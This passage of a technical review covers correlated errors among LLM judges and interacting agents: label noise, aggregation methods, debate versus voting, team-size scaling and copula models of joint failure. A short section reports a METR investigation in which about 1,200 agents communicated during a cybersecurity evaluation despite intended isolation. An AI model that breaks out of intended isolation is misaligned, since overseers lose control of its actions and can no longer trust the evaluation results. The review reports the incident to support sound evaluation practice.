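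Human disagreement measures how much an item divides people, but an item that is obvious to people can still mislead every model. The judges in Kohli's panel tended to see contradictions that the annotators did not. Only 16.5% of the items had "contradicts" as their correct label, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the cases in which all nine judges failed. If people agree on such an item, it counts as easy by the human measure, and the judges' joint failure is treated as shared error.

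Difficulty inferred from the models' answers would class the same item as hard because the models got it wrong, so it could count the judges' shared bias as difficulty. The estimate of shared error tends to be too high with the human measure and can be too low with the inferred one.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models find the same cases hard to judge. Eight people and 17 open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues predicted each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predictions on average.

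This measure of difficulty correlated at only 0.145 between people and models, over 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect. Consistency was hard for models on 74.7% of summaries and for people on 50.8%, while coherence was hard for models on 34.8% and for people on 57.3%. Noise in the ratings, which came from only eight people, probably lowered the correlation. The measure also captures scattered ratings better than shared mistakes, since an error that all the models make on every aspect of a summary would count as part of its quality. Even so, Cong and colleagues give good reason to doubt that human disagreement is a good proxy for what models find hard.

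Human disagreement is still a sensible baseline for a designer who is considering replacing some model judges with people and needs to know which of the models' errors people would not make.

### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

A wrong label can make independent judges appear to share errors, because it turns every correct verdict on that item into a recorded mistake. Suppose the judges err independently on a share e of yes-or-no items, and a share q of the labels is wrong. The judges then appear to err on e of the correctly labelled items and 1 − e of the others. Their recorded error rate is m = e + q − 2eq, and the formula for the error correlation gives

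φ = q(1 − q)(1 − 2e)² / [m(1 − m)]

If judges truly err on 10% of items (e) and 10% of the labels are wrong (q), φ is 0.39, about the same as in Kohli's panel, even though the judges err independently. But the recorded error rate would be only 18%, compared with about 32% in the study. To match both φ and the recorded error rate, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong and the judges would have to truly err on 16% of items.

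The labels are unlikely to contain that many outright mistakes, but some are close to arbitrary. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges failed, 36 were in the band with the most human disagreement. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. On average, 35.3% of the annotators had given the panel's answer. In many of these joint failures, therefore, the panel sided with a large minority of people.

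Kohli acknowledges that a majority label may only record a preference, and also compares the panel's mix of votes with the annotators' mix. The distance between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 on the items with the least disagreement to 0.35 on those with the most. Part of this rise would occur in any panel of nine. If people split 50–30–20 over the three labels, the mix of votes from nine of them chosen at random would be, on average, 0.18 away from the full group's mix.

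The 179 items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed provide a better answer to the objection, because few of their labels can be arbitrary. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on these items, so ambiguity probably explains some, but not most, of the apparent shared error.

RewardBench avoids majority labels, but some of its labels can still be wrong. When judges are accurate, a few wrong labels are enough to produce a high correlation between their measured errors. If 3% of labels are wrong and judges err independently on 5% of items, the formula gives a correlation of 0.33, compared with the 0.44 that Kohli measured on RewardBench.

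In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, to find wrong labels. They fitted each item's results twice, once assuming that a sufficiently strong model would always match the label and once assuming that it never would. A label is suspect if the second fit is better, because that means stronger models tend not to match it. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect items were mislabelled.

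However, GPT-5.4 decided whether a label was wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models. If those models share a misconception, this procedure could count a correct label as wrong. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found obvious mistakes, so many of the detections are real. A panel study could use their method to choose items for people to check, but should not delete flagged items automatically, since that would also remove genuine shared errors.

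Wrong labels do less harm when the aim is to rank models. In a simulation with 15% wrong labels, *BigO(Bench)* (2025) found that treating label errors as separate for each model overstated the random variation in score differences by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. A wrong label affects both models, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between their scores, but not in a count of items that both models get wrong.

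### What better aggregation can recover

Kohli tested whether a better voting rule could close the gap to the simulated panel. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by accuracy, which requires labels, gave 72.2%. Across all four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI they reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%.

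Adding more judges of this kind would not help much. Groups of five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and removing any one of six judges slightly raised the panel's accuracy.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make a panel worth about two independent votes perform like three. That does not follow from the effective number of votes, which describes the variance of a vote and does not limit the accuracy of the best rule for combining votes. It may also be unfair to expect any rule to close the gap. If the labels of some items are nearly arbitrary, no rule could be right on 94% of the items.

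Other studies found larger gains from modelling dependence. In the six-judge version of Balasubramanian and colleagues' test, their fullest model of interactions between judges was 7 to 8 points more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead model judges' scores as reflecting an answer's quality and a few hidden factors, such as its length, that influence many judges at once.

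The CARE method first separates direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. One version assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly. Another sorts the judges into three groups that appear independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then estimates quality from how the groups' scores vary together, much as the error rates of three independent agents can be calculated from their agreement rates.

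On six classification and preference tasks, the version of CARE with three groups beat majority voting by 3.3 to 21.4 points. Dawid and Skene's method was far less consistent, with a gain of 10.5 points on one task and losses of 15 points on two others. The version of CARE that relies on the strongest factor fell 8 points below majority voting on one task, so the choice of version also matters. On numerical ratings, Zhao and colleagues report an error reduction of up to 26.8% relative to majority voting. Relative to the best alternative on the same dataset, the reduction was about 8%.

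These studies used different judges and tasks from Kohli's, so they do not show how much of the gap on those items CARE or the interaction model would close. CARE also depends on separating quality from shared bias. If bias were the strongest factor, the first version would treat it as quality, and a designer would need some human ratings to detect the error.

### Finding shared errors without labels

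Gorbett and colleagues study two models that check the same claims when nobody has the correct answers. They call it a false agreement when both models accept a false claim. To detect some false agreements, they give the models complementary pairs of claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

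The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the rate can be shown to be at least 6% without any labels.

This check cannot detect the other four errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, just as two correct answers would be. Training a model to be consistent can therefore make its shared errors harder to find without making them less common.

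Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can certify more from the models' verdicts alone without assuming something about which claims are true. The highest possible rate of false agreement is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim. If that share were 90% in the example, the verdicts would be compatible with any rate from 6% to 90%. Estimators such as Dawid and Skene's narrow this range by assuming independence, but they can fail badly. On a dataset of film reviews, the method's estimated upper limit on false agreement was too low for 51 of 78 model pairs.

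A certified shared error is not evidence of dependence. Two models that each accept both claims in half of the pairs, independently of each other, would both do so in a quarter of the pairs. To tell whether shared errors occur more often than chance predicts, an analyst needs the models' error rates on false claims, and therefore some labels. The check shows that the models fail together, which matters to anyone relying on their agreement, but it can't replace a test of independence.

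Its coverage also varies widely. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, four of which allowed complementary pairs. When they read each verdict from the probability the model gave to "Yes", contradictions certified 71–98% of false agreements. Much of this coverage came from the models' bias toward "Yes". Raising the threshold for a yes lowered the range to 30–78%.

They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activations. After training on both claims of each pair, the probes rarely gave contradictory verdicts, and on a dataset of questions about short passages the check certified as little as 5% of the false agreements of one kind of probe. The guarantee also requires well-formed pairs. If a designer generates complements automatically and some pairs contain two true claims, accepting both claims in those pairs is not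 an error.

### Pairing models from different families

People often look for independent judges by choosing models from different developers. In Kohli's panel, this made little difference. Pairs from different families had a mean correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for the only two same-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its 21 judges are combinations of model and prompt, so some same-family pairs may be the same model with two prompts.

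Gorbett and colleagues measured how pairing models from different families affects error correlation and false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. With probes that compare a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, pairing across families cut the mean error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

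The identity for joint errors explains why the benefit is so small. To keep accuracy comparable, Gorbett and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the three families that had more than one model. With the first kind of probe, the part of false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the part that independent errors would produce rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Total false agreement therefore fell by about one percentage point, while the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

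Choosing the least correlated pair of judges was worse still. On a dataset of simple factual statements, the judges in that pair both accepted the same 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because they were less accurate individually. Model family may be a reasonable tie-breaker between equally accurate judges, but a designer with a few hundred labelled items would do better to count how often both judges in each pair are wrong on the same item.

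### Ranking the claims on which two models agree

Contradictions can prove that some agreements are false, but a reviewer still has to find the other false ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accept, from most to least likely to be false. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false agreement ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

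| Ranking method | Probes based on averages | Probes based on logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector, trained on other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector works well when it is trained on labelled examples of the same kind, but designers who have such labels need it least. On the factual statements, reviewing the tenth of agreements it ranked most suspicious found 78% of false agreements when it was trained on that dataset, but 38% when it was trained on the others. For some model pairs, the detector trained on other datasets did much worse than chance and ranked correct agreements as the most suspicious.

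The confidence score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it beat the transferred detector with both kinds of probe. It is therefore more practical on unfamiliar data, though it still ranks many false agreements below correct ones.

In these tests, a detector of shared errors that used only the better model's activations was slightly more accurate than one that used both models' activations, so combining them revealed no additional trace of the errors. A probe trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones was better at finding shared errors than either detector, with a score of 0.90.

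## Studies of agents that influence one another

The judges in the previous section never saw each other's verdicts. In a debate, each agent reads the others' replies and may change its own, so answers that were independent given the item at the start do not stay independent. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no item correctly, independently of one another, and each then adopts the majority answer. Their vote is right 64.8% of the time both before and after the exchange, because the majority answer does not change. But each agent's own accuracy rises to 64.8%, and the correlation between their errors on the item rises from 0 to 1. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, since unanimous answers are right 77% of the time before the exchange but only 64.8% of the time afterwards, when every answer is unanimous.

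### Separating contact from earlier shared error

Copies of one model share most of their errors from the start, so correlated answers after a debate do not prove that the debate caused the correlation. An experimenter therefore has to record each agent's answer before the agents have any contact.

Even then, agents may change their answers only because they get a second attempt. In the estimation experiments described earlier, agents that reread only their own replies improved about as much as agents that debated. A good experiment includes such a control group. It can also vary how many peers each agent sees. If contact causes convergence, agents that see more peers should converge more.

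### Debate compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a vote on five agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. They used seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The average accuracies after two rounds were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
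| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, each agent sees all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each agent sees some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Further rounds of debate mostly lowered accuracy. But for Qwen, voting's advantage came entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, two rounds of debate among all agents averaged 70.3%, and voting averaged 69.1%. Each benchmark had only 100 to 300 questions, so a difference this small may be due to chance. For Llama, voting was also ahead on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

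Whether debate or the vote scores higher can depend on how answers are extracted from the agents' replies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% under an earlier study's extraction rules. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with a clearly marked answer, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the gains earlier studies attributed to debate may therefore have come from replies that were easier to parse.

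### Debate as an urn of coloured balls

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's beliefs as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to its colour's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose N identical agents all see each other, and a share p of the S balls in each urn has the correct colour. On average, Np of the N answers are correct, so

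expected new share = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates drift toward the right or the wrong answer, but the drifts cancel on average. For example, suppose three of five balls have the correct colour, and each of five agents adds a ball matching its answer. The share of balls with the correct colour starts at 60%, rises to 80% if all five agents answer correctly, and falls to 40% if only one does.

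Because all the urns receive the same balls, the agents' errors become correlated. On this item the correlation is 0 before contact, 0.05 after one exchange and about 0.08 after three. Each agent's expected accuracy stays at 60%, but on a yes-or-no item the accuracy of the vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7% after one exchange. The theorem concerns only each agent's expected accuracy, so it does not guarantee that a vote after debate is as accurate as a vote before it.

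The theorem requires that each agent's belief in the correct answer match, on average, the beliefs of the agents it sees. This condition holds for identical agents that all see each other, but it can fail if they are arranged in a line or a ring. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the pooled beliefs of agents that are not identical, provided that every agent sees all the others and all the urns hold the same number of balls.

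A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A correct proof and a wrong guess each add one ball, so debate can't favour the truth in this model. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether agents can recognise better arguments, as supporters of debate expect them to.

The data only partly fit the model. Average accuracy changed little from round to round on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, single Qwen agents were right 81.4% of the time, while the published series for debating agents starts at 54.0%. If that series begins after the first exchange, as its numbering suggests, it looks flat only because it omits the largest change.

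Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate toward correct answers. When an agent that gave the correct answer had to keep it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This rule requires knowing the correct answer, and it also locks in lucky guesses from any round. Two practical versions, which used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, made debate more accurate on average, but neither beat the simple vote.

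### A scaling law for team size

Larger teams give agents more peers to imitate. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of up to 30 agents and fitted a formula for how much variety remains in their answers. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data showed that each person contributes less as the group grows.

For each item, they calculate the entropy of the team's answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents that give a particular answer. The effective team size is 2 to the power H. It is 1 if all the agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and N if all N answers differ. After averaging over items, they find the values of c and β that best fit

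effective size / N = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

This is the formula for the effective number of votes with cN^(−β) in place of a constant correlation, so the correlation can shrink as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

Despite the similar formula, this effective size counts different answers and does not measure whether errors are independent. It is 1 when the agents are always right, and it can be large when they all fail if they give many different wrong answers.

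The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Agents answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate condition they saw all their peers' answers, and in the self-correction condition only their own. The results for 30 agents were:

| Task | Condition | Effective size | Team accuracy | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong |
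|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 1.12 | 57.9% | 80% | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 1.21 | 58.7% | 69% | 24% |
| GPQA | Debate | 1.15 | 31.8% | 76% | 48% |
| GPQA | Self-correction | 1.29 | 31.3% | 57% | 35% |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 1.79 | 26.4% | 47% | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 6.10 | 28.2% | 12% | 3% |

On GSM-Hard, debate reduced the variety of agents' answers. The fitted formula implies that 30 agents had an effective size of about 4.7 before they interacted, 1.8 after debate, and 6.1 after self-correction. Answers varied about as much among agents that saw replies to unrelated questions as among those that saw only their own replies. The fitted β fell from 0.25 before interaction to 0.01 after debate, so extra debating agents added almost no new answers.

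On MMLU-Hard, the formula implies an effective size of only 1.07 before debate, so there was almost no variety for debate to remove. Bertalanič and Fortuna's statement that independent samples have zero correlation by construction is true only for a fixed item. Across items, their agents' errors had a correlation of 0.957 before any agent had seen another's answer.

Debate and self-correction did not differ significantly in team accuracy on any task. But on GSM-Hard, debate made agreement much less informative about whether an answer was correct. More than half of the unanimous answers were wrong after debate, compared with about a quarter after self-correction. Designers who use unanimity to decide which answers to trust would therefore do better to check for it before the agents talk.

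When agents revised their work after rereading only their own answers, team accuracy on GSM-Hard rose 18.2 percentage points over the first vote. A study without this self-correction control would have credited that gain to debate. The first prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the second attempt may have helped mainly because agents could use the working they had already written. The gain is also evidence against the urn model, which predicts no average improvement from self-correction.

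### How much correlation came from contact

To remove the effect of item difficulty, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared how often two agents were both right after revision with the rate expected under independence, given the team's first-round accuracy on the same item. On MMLU-Hard, this adjusted correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after reading unrelated replies.

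A change in accuracy can raise the adjusted correlation even when agents are independent. If independent agents improve from 50% to 70% on an item, both are right 49% of the time instead of 25%, and the adjusted correlation is 0.96. The difference between debate and self-correction, about 0.4, is therefore better evidence of peer influence than the 0.74 alone.

More contact also produced more agreement on GSM-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that an agent outside the largest group adopts that group's answer with probability a for each member it sees. Under this assumption, when most agents already agree, seeing k peers in each of t rounds multiplies the remaining disagreement by about (1 − a)^(kt), so four peers in one round should have the same effect as one peer in each of four rounds.

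In teams of ten, agreement on GSM-Hard rose from 0.48–0.54 when kt was 2 to 0.66–0.69 when kt was 12. Agreement on MMLU-Hard did not rise, presumably because it was already close to 0.9. Settings with the same kt gave similar but not identical agreement, and those with a single round of contact matched the others least closely.

### Predicting large teams from small ones

A designer could use the formula to decide whether a larger team is worth the cost. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. The error was 8.3% with a constant correlation, so the extra parameter helps only a little overall, mainly where variety keeps growing with team size.

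The formula was less accurate for teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. On MMLU-Hard, the fitted ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9, which Bertalanič and Fortuna take as evidence that different architectures add independent information. The fitted values predict an effective size of 1.80 for 30 mixed agents, but the measured size was 1.34. Mixing models increased variety by less than the ceiling suggests, and more variety does not by itself make a team more accurate.

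### Groups that settle on a convention

Interacting agents can also develop a shared preference when no answer is correct. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if the words differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the wider group.

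Flint and colleagues simulated large groups with less computation by recording the probability that a model chooses each word for every possible memory, then sampling choices from these probabilities. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, and all agents in a group used the same model.

Groups often developed preferences that single agents lacked. GPT-4o agents initially had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs. The share rose to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of a hundred and practically 100% for groups of a thousand. Interaction can also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

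In this game, a larger group makes the consensus more predictable, whereas a large group of agents that chose independently and had no initial preference would split about evenly. Early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one. Any slight tendency in how the model responds to its memory remains, and each encounter reinforces it.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups never reached consensus on two of the word pairs. Testing one agent or a small group may therefore not reveal what a large group will do. The game has no right answers, however, so it does not directly measure error rates. Flint and colleagues also did not mix models or restrict which agents could interact.

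### Dependence in task graphs

Agents can also influence one another by passing on work. A planner may split a goal into subtasks and draw a graph with an arrow from each subtask to those that need its output. A subtask's parents are the subtasks that supply its inputs. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that such systems usually assume that each output is reliable and, given its parents' outputs, independent of the others. If so, agents can work in parallel once their inputs are ready.

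According to Yao and colleagues, the assumption of conditional independence often fails because the system has no correct answers against which to check the outputs of earlier agents. Suppose one agent extracts a company's revenue from a report, and two others use it to calculate the profit margin and the tax. The revenue figure is wrong 10% of the time. Both later agents always err when it is wrong, and each errs independently 5% of the time when it is right. Each then errs 14.5% of the time, and both err 10.2% of the time, compared with the 2.1% that multiplying their error rates would give. Their errors are independent given whether the revenue figure is right, but the system has no correct figure to compare it with.

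*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* examines agents whose components each give consistent probabilities but whose combined forecast is inconsistent. For example, one component might put the chance of rain at 60% while another puts the chance of rain and wind together at 70%. The paper measures the distance from the combined forecast to the nearest consistent one, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. When the system takes each number from one component, checking the components separately is enough only if no constraint links their numbers.

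Yao and colleagues' remedy, SeqCV, runs the subtasks one after another and gives each agent all the earlier results that have passed a check. The system checks a short piece of text at a time and keeps it only if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the text and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Accuracy on reasoning and coordination tasks improved by up to 30% over existing systems. Yao and colleagues also report faster effective progress than with parallel work, because the system does not repeatedly correct the same inconsistency.

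The largest gain, 30%, combines the effects of sequential work, checking and smaller subtasks. SeqCV relies on agreement between models, so it can accept an error that they share. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead has the planner write explicit tests for the type, format and correctness of each output. These tests can catch errors that several models share, but if the planner misinterprets the task, its tests may contain the same mistake.

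### Agents that were not as isolated as intended

All these experiments control which agents can communicate, but a deployed system may not. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

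The incident shows that an analyst needs evidence that agents were isolated, not just meant to be, before treating their results as independent. The analyst should treat agents that may have communicated as a possible single source of error.

One incident cannot show how often isolation fails. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but METR's analysis covers only those that took part in the communication, over about a week. Estimating that rate would require checking a representative sample of evaluations, including those in which nobody had noticed a problem.

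## Robustness analyses: which conclusions survive without independence

Even when an analyst cannot rule out shared errors or contact between agents, a robustness analysis can show how much a conclusion depends on their absence. The analyst first derives a specific conclusion under independence, for example that a majority vote of five agents errs less often than one agent. The analyst then weakens the assumption in steps and notes where the conclusion no longer follows.

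An analyst can relax the independence assumption in steps. The first step allows a common cause that makes every agent fail on some items. The second allows a hidden factor that raises or lowers all the agents' chances of error together. The third allows dependence to differ between items whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. Finally, the analyst assumes only each agent's own error rate.

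### Five agents, step by step

Suppose five agents each err on 20% of yes-or-no items, whichever answer is correct:

| Assumption about errors | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| All fail on 5% of items, otherwise independent | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Hidden factor, with the same pairwise correlation | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| All wrongly say yes on 10% of "no" items, otherwise independent | 8.4% | 5.0% |
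| Only individual error rates known | 0–33.3% | 0–20% |

With the common cause in the second row, each agent still errs on 20% of items overall. The cause makes all the agents err on the same 5% of items. Each agent's other errors, which make up 15% of all items, fall within the remaining 95%, so its error rate there is 15.8%. A majority of five is wrong on 3.1% of those remaining items, or 2.9% of all items. Adding the 5% on which every agent errs gives a majority error rate of 7.9%.

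Voting still works far better than relying on one agent. It remains better unless the common cause accounts for all the agents' errors, in which case the vote is only as good as a single agent. But joint failure is no longer negligible once there is a common cause. If the agents were independent, all five would fail on about one item in 3,000, and the common cause raises that to one in 20.

A common cause that only makes errors more likely can reduce a vote's accuracy more than one that makes every agent err. Suppose the agents err 60% of the time on a quarter of items and 6.7% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is still 20%, but a majority of five errs on 17.3% of items. A very large group would err on 25%, which is worse than a single agent, as in the easy-and-hard example.

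### When agreement is too good to be true

If the five agents err independently, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time. With the common cause, it is right 88.9% of the time, while the majority in a 4–1 split is right 99.3% of the time. The split verdict is more reliable because the dissenting vote rules out the common cause.

Adding agents can make unanimity even less convincing. With the same common cause, unanimous verdicts are right 91% of the time for three agents, 77% for ten and 38% for twenty. Twenty agents that each err on 15.8% of ordinary items will rarely all be right on the same item, so when they all agree, the common cause is the more likely explanation.

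Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. They calculate that some analyses of the prime-number tests used in cryptography underestimated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

The 4–1 split is so reliable here only because the common cause, when it misleads the agents, misleads all five. If it usually misled only four of them, a 4–1 split would be suspect too.

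### A hidden factor behind every agent's errors

A Gaussian copula represents shared difficulty as a matter of degree. Each agent j has a hidden score on each item:

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

U is shared by all agents and might represent how clear the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to agent j. Both follow the standard normal distribution. An agent errs when its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match that agent's error rate. The latent correlation ρ controls how strongly the scores move together, so the analyst can vary the dependence without changing any error rate.

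The latent correlation ρ in a copula is larger than the error correlation φ it produces. In the five-agent example, the common cause gives a φ of 0.21, which a copula matches with a ρ of about 0.38.

The two models then have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations, but different group error rates. The common-cause model concentrates the shared errors on a few items where all five agents fail. The copula model spreads them over many items where three or four fail, so the majority is wrong more often (12.9% of items instead of 7.9%) and all five are wrong less often (1.3% instead of 5.0%).

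As the number of agents grows, the majority's error rate in the copula model falls toward

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is each agent's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This limit is 8.5% in the example, compared with 5% under the common cause. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that no rule for combining the votes can do better in this model, if yes and no are equally common and agents are equally accurate on both.

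### Choosing a panel when errors are correlated

Turkmen and colleagues also consider a designer who can query only k models per question. If the models err independently and each is better than chance, the k most accurate models form the best panel. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more to the panel than a more accurate one, because it is right on questions the other members get wrong.

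Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most additional information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. They tested it on 8,366 yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer to a medical exam question was correct. The latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families. The first four models chosen by accuracy alone all came from OpenAI, while the new method chose models from several developers.

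The improvement was small. Five-model panels chosen by the new method erred on 16.3% of the test questions, compared with 17.0% for panels of the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, six-model panels chosen by the new method erred on 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for panels of the six most accurate models and about 15% for GPT-4.1 alone. Accounting for correlation when choosing models therefore made panels slightly better than their best member, rather than no better.

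Rewarding diversity in itself did not help. A rival criterion rewarded accuracy but penalised models for giving the same answers as those already chosen. On the medical questions, the second model selected under this criterion had 66.0% accuracy, and the selected group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Larger panels eventually did worse, with an error rate of 17.1% for all 13 models on MMLU. The extra models may still have carried useful information. Turkmen and colleagues estimated the best answer separately for each pattern of votes, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 questions available for estimation. A rule that needs less data, such as a weighted vote, might have lost less accuracy.

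### The all-wrong rate of 67 models

Panels, routers and cascades (systems that pass hard questions from a cheap model to a stronger one) usually return an answer that one of their models gave. A system that does this is wrong whenever all its models are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this to derive a ceiling on accuracy. If all the models are wrong on a fraction β of questions, the system can be right on at most 1 − β of them, so its largest possible gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. The ceiling does not apply to a system that can write a new answer, such as a model that reads several failed attempts and finds the mistake.

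Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All the models were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The best model was right on 83.6%, so perfect routing could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

The pairwise correlations predicted a much lower all-wrong rate. A copula with the average latent correlation of 0.78 gave 2.1%, and one with a separate correlation for every pair gave 2.3%. Chen also tried a Clayton copula, which makes extreme joint failures more common than a Gaussian copula does, and got 2.6%.

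An earlier version of the analysis made the gap look far larger because it treated the average φ of 0.53 as a latent correlation. This gave a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which was 32 times too low. After Chen corrected the calibration, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

Chen attributes the remaining gap to a common cause that makes all the models fail at once, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent. If the five-agent example had 67 agents, the common cause would still make all of them fail on 5% of items, but the copula with the same φ would predict less than 0.01%. The real data show a milder version of this pattern, with the ratio of observed to predicted all-wrong rates rising steadily with the number of models in random subsets of the 67. As the parity example in the theory section showed, pairwise correlations do not determine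 how often a whole group fails, so a designer who needs β has to measure it directly.

Estimating the all-wrong rate precisely takes many questions. Seventeen failures out of 330 are compatible with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which a person could check by reading all 17. Chen also left out models that reason at length before answering, so the ceiling may be higher for the strongest current systems.

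Other tasks gave similar results, with even fewer failures. All 18 models tested on programming failed the same 5 of 63 problems, about three times as many as a copula predicted. The accepted solutions to these problems had passed the same grader, which makes grading mistakes less likely.

### Why a copula can fit one study and fail in another

Turkmen and colleagues found that a Gaussian copula closely reproduced how many of their 12 models failed together on the medical questions. This finding is compatible with the 67-model result, which Chen presents as the opposite conclusion. A copula fitted to pairs is exact for two models, but its error can grow with each model added, so it may work well for 12 models and poorly for 67.

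The question formats also differ. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models had to answer the same questions in their own words, all 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%).

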